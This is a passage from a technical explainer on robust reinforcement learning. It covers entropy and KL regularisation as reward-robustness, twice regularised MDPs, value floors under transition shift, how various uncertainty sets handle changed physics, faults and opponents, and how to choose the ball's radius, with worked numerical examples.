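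Suppose R is a ball, where the squared changes ρ(a) sum to at most δ_r². The penalty is then δ_r‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. The penalty is δ_r for a deterministic policy and smaller for a mixed one, because the adversary can't cut every reward by δ_r at once. If two actions are worth 9 and 8, the agent always picks the better one until δ_r exceeds 1, the gap between them. At δ_r = 2, it picks the better one about 69% of the time.

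The correspondence also runs the other way. According to *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), any convex charge on the policy has a matching reward set, which the charge's convex conjugate defines. For the charge τ KL(π‖μ), the set contains every change ρ with

E_μ[exp(−ρ/τ)] ≤ 1

The adversary can therefore cut the reward for one action only if it raises the reward for another. In the example with τ = 1, its worst response to the agent's policy lowers the reward for A by 0.38 and raises the reward for B by 0.62. Both actions are then worth 8.62, so the agent gains nothing by changing its policy.

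*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a similar result for the entropy bonus over N steps. The adversary may choose any reward function r̃ for which log Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)), summed over the steps and averaged over the policy's runs, is at most δ. With τ = 1 and δ = 0, its worst choice is r̃ = r − log π, and the policy's worst-case return equals its ordinary return plus its entropy. The theorem states this equality for positive δ, but it holds only at δ = 0, because a positive δ lowers the worst-case return by exactly δ. This shift doesn't change which policy is best.

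At δ = 0, though, every reward function in the set is at least as high as the nominal one. The entropy-regularised value is then higher than the policy's nominal return, so it isn't a guarantee for the nominal reward. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) correct for this by adding log k to the budget at each step, which brings the nominal reward into the set.

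The same constant explains two apparently opposite findings about τ. Eysenbach and Levine found, to their surprise, that a larger entropy weight shrinks the set of rewards, while Ashlag and colleagues proved that a larger weight enlarges it for a related regulariser. With the constant included, the adversary cannot lower any reward when τ is near zero, and when τ is very large it can make any change that does not lower the average reward over actions.

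The equivalence remains in use. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the entropy and KL objectives as reward-robust problems.

### Why changed transitions need a second term

The harm from a change in transitions depends on the values of the next states, since moving probability between two states of equal value does nothing. Derman and colleagues showed that the charge must therefore include V. If the changes to the transition probabilities lie in a ball of radius δ_P, measured like the ball of rewards, the total charge in a state is

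‖π‖ ( δ_r + γ δ_P ‖V‖ )

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of all states. They call the result a twice regularised, or R², MDP.

Ashlag and colleagues proved that a regulariser depending only on the policy and the nominal transitions cannot equal the loss from worst-case transitions unless it is zero. If every reward is zero, the return is zero under any transitions, so the regulariser must be zero. Since it doesn't depend on the rewards, it must then be zero for all rewards. The R² regulariser avoids this because it depends on the rewards through V.

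The R² formula is simple because its ball includes tables that aren't probability distributions. The adversary can remove probability without putting it anywhere else, which lowers the value of every action equally. In the two-action example, the states are worth 10, 0 and 8, so ‖V‖ is about 12.8. With a separate ball of radius 0.1 for each action, A and B both lose about 1.28, and A stays ahead at any radius. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, an extended version of the earlier paper, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) note that later work restricts the ball to probability distributions, which gives less conservative policies but takes more computation.

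If all state-action pairs have the same radius, as in their experiments, the penalty at the fixed point is the same at every step. As with contamination sets, this constant doesn't change the best policy in an infinite-horizon problem, but it can in a task that ends, because finishing sooner avoids some of the penalties.

The radius also has to be small. The usual robust operator is a contraction at any radius, but with γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the proof that the R² operator is a contraction needs δ_P below about 0.001. A second condition ensures that raising V never lowers the result of an update. Derman and colleagues leave its meaning open, but it reduces to requiring that δ_P not exceed the smallest transition probability out of the state. If any next state is impossible, the radius must be zero. Grid worlds, where an agent can reach only a few squares in one step, therefore fail this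 condition at any positive radius.

The clear advantage of R² is speed. On a 5 × 5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in 0.008 seconds with the ordinary operator, 0.02 seconds with R² and 54.8 seconds with the robust operator, and the R² and robust values agreed. But the robust version called an optimisation solver for every update, so the sorting and bisection methods described earlier would remove most of that gap.

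In the extended paper, the researchers trained neural networks on three simple control tasks: Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountaincar. A learning step with R² took about three times as long as one with the ordinary method and about a ninth as long as one with the robust method. When the researchers changed physical properties such as gravity, R² did about as well as the robust method, and both usually did better than the ordinary one. However, all three gave similar results when the mass of Cartpole's pole was changed.

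### Maximum-entropy training under changed transitions

Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem gives maximum-entropy learning some protection against changed transitions, but only if the agent trains on a different reward. The adversary replaces P0 with another model P. At each step, the cost of doing so is

log Σ P0(s'|s,a) / P(s'|s,a), summed over all actions a and next states s'

and the total cost, averaged over the policy's runs under P0, can be at most δ.

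The proof turns changed transitions into changed rewards. It rewrites the return under P as a return under P0, with each run weighted by how much more or less likely P makes it. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the return is at least an average of terms in log r and log(P/P0). The second kind of term acts as a change in reward, and the argument from the reward theorem then turns the worst such change into an entropy bonus. To maximise the resulting lower bound, the agent should train with the entropy bonus on the pessimistic reward

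r̄(s,a) = (1/N) log r(s,a) + entropy of P0(·|s,a)

The logarithm requires positive rewards and penalises low ones especially heavily. The entropy term favours situations with random transitions, which should be harder for the adversary to exploit. The agent can ignore this term if transitions are equally random everywhere, but otherwise needs a good model of P0 to compute it. Eysenbach and Levine stress that maximum-entropy training on r itself does not make the policy robust with respect to r.

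The printed lower bound on the worst-case return, N·exp(maximum-entropy return on r̄), is wrong because the proof replaces the limit δ with a penalty but never subtracts δ. For example, a uniformly random policy that earns 1 at every step has a return of N + h under any transitions, even with the entropy bonus, where h is its total entropy. The printed bound is at least N·e^h, which is larger. A similar bound by Ashlag and colleagues, for a different kind of entropy, does subtract the limit.

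Subtracting δ makes the bound correct but weak, because the quantity that δ limits isn't zero when P equals P0. With finitely many states and actions, it is then the logarithm of the number of possible pairs of action and next state at each step. Suppose there are two actions, and each leads to one of two next states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The policy picks between the actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. If the reward is always 1, a 10-step run earns 10 under any model. With δ just large enough to allow P0, the corrected bound guarantees about 0.08.

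Eysenbach and Levine also prove that δ is at least N times the policy's average entropy. They conclude that a larger entropy weight gives a larger robust set, and that the minimum entropy many implementations enforce also sets a minimum size for the set. This lower limit doesn't establish much on its own, because every transition model uses at least log k of the budget per step, and a policy's entropy is at most log k. A budget equal to the entropy therefore admits no model unless the policy is uniformly random.

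They acknowledge that their set differs from the usual KL set and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over KL sets. Derman and colleagues add that the analysis handles rewards and transitions separately, so it does not cover the case where both change.

### What the experiments found

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than their bound. In one, they trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent with an entropy weight of 0.01 had learned many routes and often got round the obstacle, while the agent with a weight of 0.00001 almost always hit it. In another test, they moved the puck 20 steps into each run. Every agent succeeded when the puck was not moved, but only the one with the largest entropy weight handled large displacements.

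In a peg-insertion task, an optimiser searched for the worst position of the hole. Both standard and maximum-entropy agents succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only a little. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and beyond 2 centimetres neither did. On tasks in which the masses of objects changed after training, maximum-entropy training with a large entropy weight did at least as well as PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two robust methods that train against an adversary. The authors conclude that the protection appears only at fairly large entropy weights.

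As described, these agents trained on the tasks' usual rewards, so the results don't test the theorem about r̄. Blocked paths and shifted targets also suit an agent that has learned several ways to do a task. The mass tests are more informative because a heavier object can make every route harder.

Another experiment tested robustness to reward changes on four simulated control tasks. Standard and maximum-entropy agents both earned high ordinary rewards, but only the maximum-entropy agents did well under the worst-case reward r − log π. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the expected value of r − log π is the maximum-entropy objective with τ = 1. A fairer test used 10 small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. The researchers searched for a reward whose maximum-entropy policy would do well in the worst case over all five functions. On average, this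 method reached 0.91 of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 0.60 for choosing at random and 0.56 for training on the lowest reward of each action.

Later work is more mixed. Ashlag and colleagues argue that policy entropy usually spreads random actions around a single route, so one large obstacle can block the agent. They recommend a bonus for the entropy of the states the agent visits. In their manipulation task with an obstacle on the best route, agents with this bonus often got past it, though the benefit depended on how many runs the researchers used to evaluate the policy during training. They also prove that entropy bonuses can do unlimited damage to an agent whose objective focuses on its worst runs. Still, policy entropy often helped with changed transitions in their experiments.

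*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on two chaotic systems, Lorenz and KS, that added noise to the agent's observations but left the transitions unchanged. Raising the entropy weight improved robustness on both systems at first. Further increases continued to help on Lorenz but reduced robustness on KS. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that the entropy bonus can also steer training towards a worse policy in complex control problems.

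### A different "distributionally robust" method

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) also uses a worst case over a KL ball, but the ball surrounds the agent's current policy and the transitions stay fixed. In each state, an adversary may replace the policy's action probabilities with any others within a given KL divergence. Its best choice is to multiply the probability of each action by exp(−Q/λ) and rescale. With a fixed λ, this gives a soft minimum over actions. If the policy chooses evenly between actions worth 9 and 8, and λ = 1, the soft minimum is about 8.38, compared with an average of 8.5 and a soft maximum of 8.62.

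The method aims to avoid overrating a policy when there is little data about it. The radius in each state shrinks as the agent visits that state more often, so the method approaches the ordinary optimal policy in the limit. A ball that guards against a changed environment would have to keep its size however much training data the agent had.

Smirnova and colleagues compared their algorithm, distributionally robust soft actor-critic (DR-SAC), with ordinary SAC on Hopper and Walker2D, two simulated walking robots. Over 100 test runs, the standard deviation of DR-SAC's return was 76% lower on Hopper and 78% lower on Walker2D, and the average return did not differ significantly. They measured robustness to estimation error and kept the robots' physics the same in training and testing.

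## Which environment shifts do these operators guard against?

A policy regulariser protects mainly against changed rewards, so protection against changed transitions has to come from the uncertainty set or the penalty. The uncertainty set's guarantee has a short proof, which also shows the guarantee's limits.

### A floor under the policy's reward

Suppose an agent follows a policy π whose robust value is V, and each state and action has its own ball. The robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy, given earlier, values each action using the lowest average of V over its ball. Now let the agent act in a real environment where the next-state distribution at every step is some member of the ball for the current state and action. The lowest average is never higher than the average under that member, so

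V(s_t) ≤ E[ r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) ]

where r_t is the reward at step t, and the expectation is over what the real environment does next, given everything that has happened so far. The same inequality applies to V(s_{t+1}), and substituting it n − 1 times gives

V(s_0) ≤ E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_{n−1} ] + γ^n E[ V(s_n) ]

V never exceeds 1/(1−γ), so the last term shrinks to zero as n grows. The right side then converges to the policy's expected discounted reward in the real environment, so that reward is at least V(s_0).

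The proof doesn't require the transitions to be the same at every step, so the real ones can drift, follow the seasons or depend on the whole history of the process, as long as they stay in the ball. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) points out that an environment with hidden variables looks history-dependent to an agent that can't see them, even if the full system is Markov. For example, suppose the owner of the breakable machine from earlier can see whether it works but not how worn it is. It breaks with probability 0.001 per step for the first 100 steps and 0.008 after that. With γ = 0.99, a KL ball of radius 0.01 around the nominal 0.001 allows any breakdown probability up to about 0.0082, so the ball's floor of 55 applies, and the machine earns about 79.

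The floor also holds when value iteration stops early, because the proof requires only that one exact robust update never lowers V. Every round meets this condition if rewards are nonnegative and the starting table is all zeros. An agent that picks the best action according to an unfinished table then earns at least the values in that table.

The floor doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best one for the new environment. Under the KL ball of radius 0.01, the owner trades the machine for the safe income worth 60. The ball contains breakdown probabilities from 0 to 0.0082, and keeping the machine would be better at any probability below about 0.0067. If the nominal model is exactly right, the owner loses about 31 by trading. The next section discusses how to set the radius with this loss in mind. The floor also applies to the average over many runs and doesn't limit how badly a single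 run can go.

### When the real transitions lie outside the set

Suppose that each true next-state distribution is within total variation t of some member of the ball for that state and action. Moving an amount t of probability changes the average of V by at most t times the gap between its highest and lowest values, and that gap is at most 1/(1−γ). The one-step inequality then becomes

V(s_t) ≤ E[ r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) ] + γt/(1−γ)

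The extra term recurs at every step, discounted each time, so the policy's reward is at least

V(s_0) − γt/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and t = 0.01, the loss below the floor is at most 0.9, out of a largest possible total of 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same t, the limit is 99 out of 100, which is too loose to be useful.

This is the robust counterpart of the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how much the value of one policy can differ between two models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the classical version fails for long horizons. It charges for t of misplaced probability at every step without noticing when the total passes 1. They track instead how much probability the two models still share. The models agree on at least 1 − t of the probability at each step, so after k steps they still share at least (1 − t)^k. The loss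 is then at most

Σ γ^k ( 1 − (1 − t)^k ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − t))

The same counting works here, because the true process can be compared with the nearest member of the ball at each step. For t = 0.01 the two limits are:

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total | Classical limit on the loss | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
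| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The classical bound exceeds the largest possible return once t is above (1−γ)/γ. The newer bound never exceeds it, but still allows a loss of 91% at γ = 0.999.

Lobel and Parr prove that this limit is exact, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. Their example has two states, one with reward 1 per step and one with reward 0. The assumed model stays in the first state forever, while the true model moves to the second with probability t at each step. This is the breakable machine with an owner who believes it never breaks. With γ = 0.99 and t = 0.01, the owner expects a return of 100 and gets about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites this result as evidence that the classical bound is structurally tight, but that is true only when t is small compared with 1 − γ.

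### Events that the nominal model rules out

The machine example is also the worst case for KL and chi-square balls. Neither ball contains a model that gives positive probability to an event the nominal model rules out, so if the nominal breakdown probability is zero, the machine's floor is 100 at any radius. That floor doesn't hold if the machine can in fact break down.

Very rare events pose a similar problem. The table gives the divergence needed to raise a breakdown probability to 0.01 from various nominal values. The last column gives KL(P0‖P), the KL divergence with its arguments swapped.

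| Nominal probability | KL | Chi-square | Total variation | Reversed KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 0.000001 | 0.082 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Total variation hardly distinguishes rare events from impossible ones, while under chi-square a one-in-a-million event is almost as hard to cover as an impossible one. KL lies in between, because the radius needed to cover a shift toward a rare event grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A modeller who wants a KL ball to cover an event that never occurred in the data can therefore give it a small nominal probability and increase the radius moderately.

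Whether a total variation ball allows events that P0 rules out depends on the definition. Yang and colleagues define every f-divergence as infinite when P allows such an event, so even their total variation ball excludes them. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that most earlier theory of total variation sets made this restriction implicitly. They drop it and prove that the total variation dual given earlier still holds. Wasserstein balls also allow events that P0 rules out.

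Reversed KL gives another set whose models can allow new events. Nilim and El Ghaoui built it by keeping every model under which the observed transitions are likely enough. With n observed transitions from a state and action, and P0 equal to their frequencies, n·KL(P0‖P) equals the logarithm of how many times less likely the data are under P than under P0. Giving a small probability to an unseen event makes the data only slightly less likely, so a model that does this can stay in the set. Models that rule out an observed event are excluded because they make the data impossible.

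In the earlier example, someone watches the machine for 200 steps, sees no breakdown and estimates the breakdown probability as zero. Suppose the uncertainty set contains every breakdown probability under which such a run is at least 5% as likely as under the estimate. The largest such probability is about 0.0149, which gives the machine a floor of about 40. If the true probability is 0.01, the machine is worth about 50, which is above this floor but below the KL ball's floor of 100.

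The reversed set also lowers the value of the safe action in the two-action example. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary can send up to 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, of any action's probability to states that P0 rules out. The value of action B, which is certain to reach a state worth 8 under P0, falls to 7.24. The value of action A falls to 7.18, compared with 7.43 under ordinary KL.

An agent may not know how to respond to an event even if the set includes it. Lu and colleagues give an example with a good state that pays 1 and a bad state that pays 0. In training, the agent starts in the good state and never leaves. The total variation ball lets the adversary send it to the bad state, where one of two actions is more likely to lead back. The agent can't find out which one by acting in the training environment, so no learning method can reliably choose well there. Lu and colleagues call this the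 curse of support shift, and it persists even if the agent reaches the bad state in training with positive but exponentially small probability. KL sets avoid the problem when that probability is zero, because they exclude states that the agent can't reach in training. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) uses a KL set for this reason in an example of a learning problem without support shift.

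None of the sets can include a next state that is missing from the model's list of states.

### Changes in physics and in random causes

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 60 test tasks for robust reinforcement learning, groups disruptions by whether they alter what the agent observes, the action it carries out or the environment itself. Only disruptions to the environment directly change its transitions, but some of the others can be rewritten as transition changes.

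Changed friction or mass alters the transitions, but whether a ball contains the change depends on how random the nominal model is. Suppose a model predicts where a robot will stop, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 centimetre. If lower friction moves the average stopping point by 1 millimetre, the KL divergence is 0.005 and the total variation is about 0.04. If it moves the point by 1 centimetre, they are 0.5 and 0.38, and at 5 centimetres they are 12.5 and 0.99. If the simulator has no randomness, even a 1-millimetre change gives an infinite KL divergence and a total variation of 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance always equals the distance moved, so it suits this kind of shift best. Because friction is the same everywhere, a rectangular ball may give a lower floor than necessary, as in the ramp example.

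Changes in a random cause, such as wind or customer demand, fit f-divergence balls more easily. Lu and colleagues apply their method to a shop that restocks without knowing tomorrow's demand. The next stock level is a fixed function of the current stock, the order and the demand. Applying the same function to two distributions never increases an f-divergence between them, so if the demand distribution moves by at most δ, every next-state distribution does too. The ball around the transitions contains all these shifts, and also some that no change in demand could produce. With a separate ball for each action, the adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Wang, Si and colleagues recommend state-rectangular sets for this kind of problem because they can require the demand distribution to be the same whatever the shop orders.

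### Faulty actuators and sensors

An occasional actuator fault fits inside a ball. Suppose the agent chooses action a, but with probability α the machinery carries out some other action b. The next-state distribution is then

(1 − α) P0(·|s,a) + α P0(·|s,b)

If a fault executes action b instead of a with probability α, the resulting transition distribution is in the contamination set with β = α, and so also in the total variation ball of radius α. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) prove in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* that planning for the worst such faults is a special case of a robust MDP. Their method, PR-MDP, is one of the two that Eysenbach and Levine used for comparison. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also notes that these faults are closely related to total variation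 sets. A KL ball may not contain the fault, because b can lead to states that a never reaches.

The fault can also change the reward, since b may pay less than a. Tessler and colleagues therefore let the rewards vary along with the transitions. An operator that keeps rewards fixed does not account for this loss of reward, which is at most α per step and α/(1−γ) in total. If the actuator fails permanently, α is 1, and no ball of moderate size is guaranteed to contain the resulting transition distribution.

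The second method in "Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control", NR-MDP, replaces every action a with (1 − α)a + αb, where b is a disturbing action. The paper compares this to a constant force, and notes that extra weight on a robot acts like a force in the opposite direction. How far the disturbance moves the next-state distribution depends on the physics, as it does for a change in friction.

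Sensor noise changes what the agent observes but not the transitions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models an adversary that changes the state the agent sees, while the environment moves on from the true state. The agent takes the action that suits the false state, so the effect on the next state depends on how the policy reacts to the error. For example, a small error near the edge of a cliff may make the agent step over it instead of away from it. A ball chosen before the policy exists can't account for that reaction.

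Sensors that fail only occasionally are easier to handle. If the reading is wrong with probability at most α at each step, whatever happened before, the agent takes the wrong action with probability at most α. The actuator argument then applies, so a total variation ball of radius α covers the change in transitions. Constant noise makes every reading slightly wrong, so there is no such limit on how often it changes the action.

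### Changed rewards

The robust Bellman operator in its usual form holds the reward fixed. *DR-SAC* (2025), which presents a KL method for neural networks, leaves reward changes out on the ground that their analysis is similar. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) includes them by treating the reward as random and giving its distribution ν a second KL ball around the nominal ν0:

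V(s) = max over a of inf { E_ν[r] + γ Σ P(s') V(s') : KL(ν‖ν0(·|s,a)) ≤ δ, KL(P‖P0(·|s,a)) ≤ δ }

The adversary chooses ν and P separately, so the infimum splits into two problems with the same kind of dual. The support limit applies to rewards too, so if an action always gives the same reward under ν0, it gives that reward under every distribution in any KL ball around ν0.

A second ball isn't necessary for small reward changes. If every reward falls by at most ε, the lower bound on the policy's return falls by at most ε/(1−γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. Neither a second ball nor this bound helps when the task itself changes, for example when the robot has to deliver a parcel to a different house.

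### New obstacles and opponents

A new obstacle changes a few transitions completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays where it is. If a crate blocks the corridor at one point, the robot stays there with probability 1. At that point, the total variation distance from the nominal distribution is 0.95, the KL divergence is 3.0 and the chi-square divergence is 19. A radius that large in every state would make the policy far too cautious, so a ball of practical size doesn't contain the blocked transition distribution.

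A weighted version of the simulation lemma is more informative here. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves that a policy's values in two models differ by at most

2γ/(1−γ)² × the average total variation between their transitions

where the average weights each state and action by how often the policy visits it in one of the models, with later visits discounted. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the corridor point accounts for 1% of the robot's discounted time under the nominal model, the average is 0.0095. With γ = 0.9, the crate then costs at most about 0.86 of the policy's nominal value, whereas the unweighted classical bound gives 85.5 on a scale that runs to 10. A policy that rarely goes near the places likely to change is therefore safer than its uncertainty set suggests.

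The floor allows for an opponent that watches the agent and adapts, because the proof lets transitions depend on history. Wang, Si and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to bid in second-price advertising auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and must then bid in first-price ones. Its competitors may respond differently to its bids and remember them. The floor holds if their behaviour keeps every next-state distribution inside the ball.

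But a skilled opponent usually moves the transition probabilities far from their training values. Suppose that action A's bad outcome is a successful block by an opponent, which happened one time in ten in training. A KL ball large enough to include an opponent who always blocks gives A a worst-case value of 0, as in the earlier figures for A.

In the robust Markov games of Lu and colleagues, two players act in each state, and the opponent may choose any of its actions. The ball surrounds only the transitions that follow each pair of actions. Each update solves a small zero-sum game between the players, with payoffs computed by the robust operator. This protects against the strongest opponent as well as a shifted environment, but requires a list of the opponent's possible moves.

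### What the penalty guarantees instead

As explained earlier, the penalty's guarantee weakens gradually as the divergence grows, instead of stopping at the edge of a ball. The proof is the one given above for the ball, with the charge added at each step. For any true transitions,

expected reward ≥ V_λ(s_0) − γλ E[ Σ γ^t D_t ]

where V_λ is the policy's penalised value and D_t the divergence of the true transitions from P0 at step t. If the divergence never exceeds d, the subtracted amount is at most γλd/(1−γ). The transitions may again vary from step to step, as in the version that Zhang and colleagues analyse.

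For the breakable machine with γ = 0.99 and a KL penalty of λ = 26, the penalised value is about 67.8. The charges accumulate only while the machine works, which gives these floors:

| True breakdown probability | KL divergence | Actual value | Floor from KL ball, δ = 0.01 | Floor from KL penalty, λ = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 91.0 | 55.3 | 67.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.004 | 66.9 | 55.3 | 60.8 |
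| 0.01 | 0.014 | 50.3 | none | 49.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.041 | 33.6 | none | 32.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.148 | 16.8 | none | 3.9 |

The penalty's floor is closest to the actual value when the breakdown probability is about 0.013, the probability the penalised adversary chooses. The floor gets looser as the breakdown probability moves away from this in either direction.

If the shifted environment allows an event that has zero probability under the nominal model, the KL divergence is infinite and the KL penalty no longer gives a useful lower bound on the policy's value. A total variation penalty still gives a finite bound, because D_t is never more than 1. With λ = 1/(1−γ), the total variation penalty gives the ordinary Bellman operator, and the guarantee subtracts at most γt/(1−γ)² for a shift of size t. This is the classical simulation bound for a policy trained without any robustness. A smaller λ gives a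 lower value when there is no shift, but the bound falls more slowly as the shift grows. With γ = 0.9 and t = 0.01, the subtraction is 0.9 for the ordinary operator (λ = 10) and 0.18 for λ = 2.

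## How large should the ball be, and what does caution cost?

A robust policy's guaranteed minimum return holds only if the real transitions lie in the ball, and a larger radius δ makes that more likely. But a larger ball also lowers the guaranteed return, and at some point it makes the agent choose a safer policy over a better one. How to choose δ depends on whether the doubt about P0 comes from limited data or from the possibility that the transitions will change later.

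### Setting the radius from data

If P0 is an estimate from recorded transitions, statistics can supply the radius. Suppose an action has 10 possible next states, and P0 holds the frequencies observed in 100 recorded transitions. For the true distribution P, the quantity 2 × 100 × KL(P0‖P) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of next states. (This is a standard distribution in statistics, not the chi-square divergence.) It stays below 16.9 in 95% of samples. The set of all P with

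KL(P0‖P) ≤ 16.9/200 ≈ 0.085

therefore contains the true distribution about 95% of the time. Nilim and El Ghaoui suggest choosing the level by this kind of large-sample approximation or by resampling the data.

The divergence here is measured from the data to the model, as in the reversed KL set described earlier. If all 10 next states are common, the divergences in the two directions are nearly equal at small radii, so 0.085 is also a reasonable radius for an ordinary KL ball. The ordinary ball doesn't keep the 95% coverage if the sample misses a rare next state.

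A whole model contains many such distributions, and this guarantee requires every one of them to lie in its set. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 sets. If each set has at most a 0.1% chance of excluding its true distribution, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. This raises the threshold from 16.9 to 27.9 and the radius to about 0.14.

Nilim and El Ghaoui's own construction is more cautious. It sets one limit on the joint likelihood of all the rows of an action's transition matrix, then lets the adversary use that full limit in every state. With 10 states and 100 samples from each, this gives a radius of about 0.57 per state, whereas separate limits with the same overall confidence give about 0.12.

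Another common recipe uses a concentration inequality, which holds for any sample size. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the resulting radius for the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation:

√( (2/n) log( S·A·2^S / α ) )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of samples for the state and action, and α is the permitted chance of failure. With 1,000 states, 5 actions, 100 samples and α = 0.05, the radius is about 3.75. No two distributions are more than 2 apart in L1 distance, so this set excludes nothing.

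At a fixed sample size, a smaller radius gives a tighter bound on the policy's shortfall but less confidence that the bound holds. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves a trade-off of this kind for very general state spaces and shows that a user who can choose both the radius and the sample size can meet any target for error and confidence.

### Choosing a radius for a change that has not happened

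No such rule exists for future changes, because recorded transitions carry no information about ice that has not yet formed. Collecting more data can reduce the protection against such changes, since the statistical radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 10,000 samples instead of 100, the rule gives a radius of 0.00085, which leaves almost no allowance for change.

Errors that are already present but don't shrink with more data are easier to handle. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a paper on robust decisions in general, picks the radius by checking how often the robust value is a valid bound on batches of data. If no candidate radius reaches the target frequency, the procedure doubles the largest one until the target is met or the ball covers everything. The doubling helps because candidates that shrink as the sample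 grows could all be too small for a persistent error. The check is informative only if the batches resemble the conditions in which the policy will be used.

Without such data, someone has to choose the radius by judgement. An engineer who believes that the breakable machine's failure rate could rise from 0.001 to at most 0.005 per step can convert that range into a KL radius of about 0.004. For the robot whose stopping point has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, an engineer who believes that friction could move the average by at most half a centimetre gets a radius of 0.125. These radii differ by a factor of about 30, so a single δ for a whole model can be far too small for some state-action pairs and far too large for others. The robust Bellman operator works just as well with a different radius for each state and action.

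Developers can also train policies at several radii, test them in simulators with altered masses or friction, and keep the best. Which radius they choose depends on how they score the tests. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) proposes a score called Robust-AUC, which is the average return over the range of the altered parameter, computed as the area under the return curve divided by the width of the range. The radius that maximises this average may be smaller than the one that gives the best worst-case return. A radius tuned on altered masses is also not guaranteed to protect against new obstacles.

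The same paper learns the shape of the uncertainty set, though someone still has to choose its overall scale. The uncertain quantities are the parameters of the transition function, such as friction in two directions. The paper argues that a ball of fixed shape leads to over-cautious policies when it is large and risky ones when it is small. Its algorithm instead computes how sensitive the next state's value is to each parameter and stretches the set in the sensitive directions. For a particle that heads for a target along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the half-widths of the set are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6.

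The researchers trained six methods in an unaltered simulator, then tested each while changing one physical parameter at a time. For each task, they averaged each method's rank over these changes. The learned shape had the best average rank on all three tasks in their main results: 1.25 for swinging up a pole, 2.25 for a standing walker and 1.25 for a walking quadruped. On the walker, however, ordinary soft actor-critic with no protection came second at 2.5, ahead of the two fixed-shape sets at 3.0 and 4.25, and the differences between methods were mostly smaller than the reported uncertainties.

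### What the policy loses when nothing changes

The loss in an unchanged environment has a simple upper limit. Let π0 be the best policy for P0 and π_δ the best policy for the ball. P0 lies in the ball, so under P0 the policy π_δ earns at least its robust value. That is at least the robust value of π0, because π_δ has the highest robust value of all. The loss from using π_δ when the nominal model is right is therefore at most

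nominal value of π0 − robust value of π0

For the choice between A and B with a KL radius of 0.1, the limit on the loss is 9 − 7.43 = 1.57 and the actual loss is 1. For the machine with a radius of 0.01, the limit is about 36 and the actual loss about 31. In Iyengar's test, described earlier, the measured loss was about 15%.

The loss in nominal value can jump as the radius grows. At any radius below about 0.007, the machine's owner keeps it and loses nothing. Above that radius, the owner trades it and loses the full 31. Under the worst model in the ball of radius 0.01, trading gains only about 5. An owner who assigned probabilities to the nominal model and this worst one would trade only if the worst one were at least 87% likely. The max-min objective uses no probabilities, so it doesn't weigh the small gain against the large loss. The user can make that comparison by computing the nominal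 and robust values of both policies at a few radii before choosing one.

### How caution adds up over many steps

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole runs is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, by the chain rule. A radius of 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) per step therefore allows a total divergence of up to 10 nats over 100 steps.

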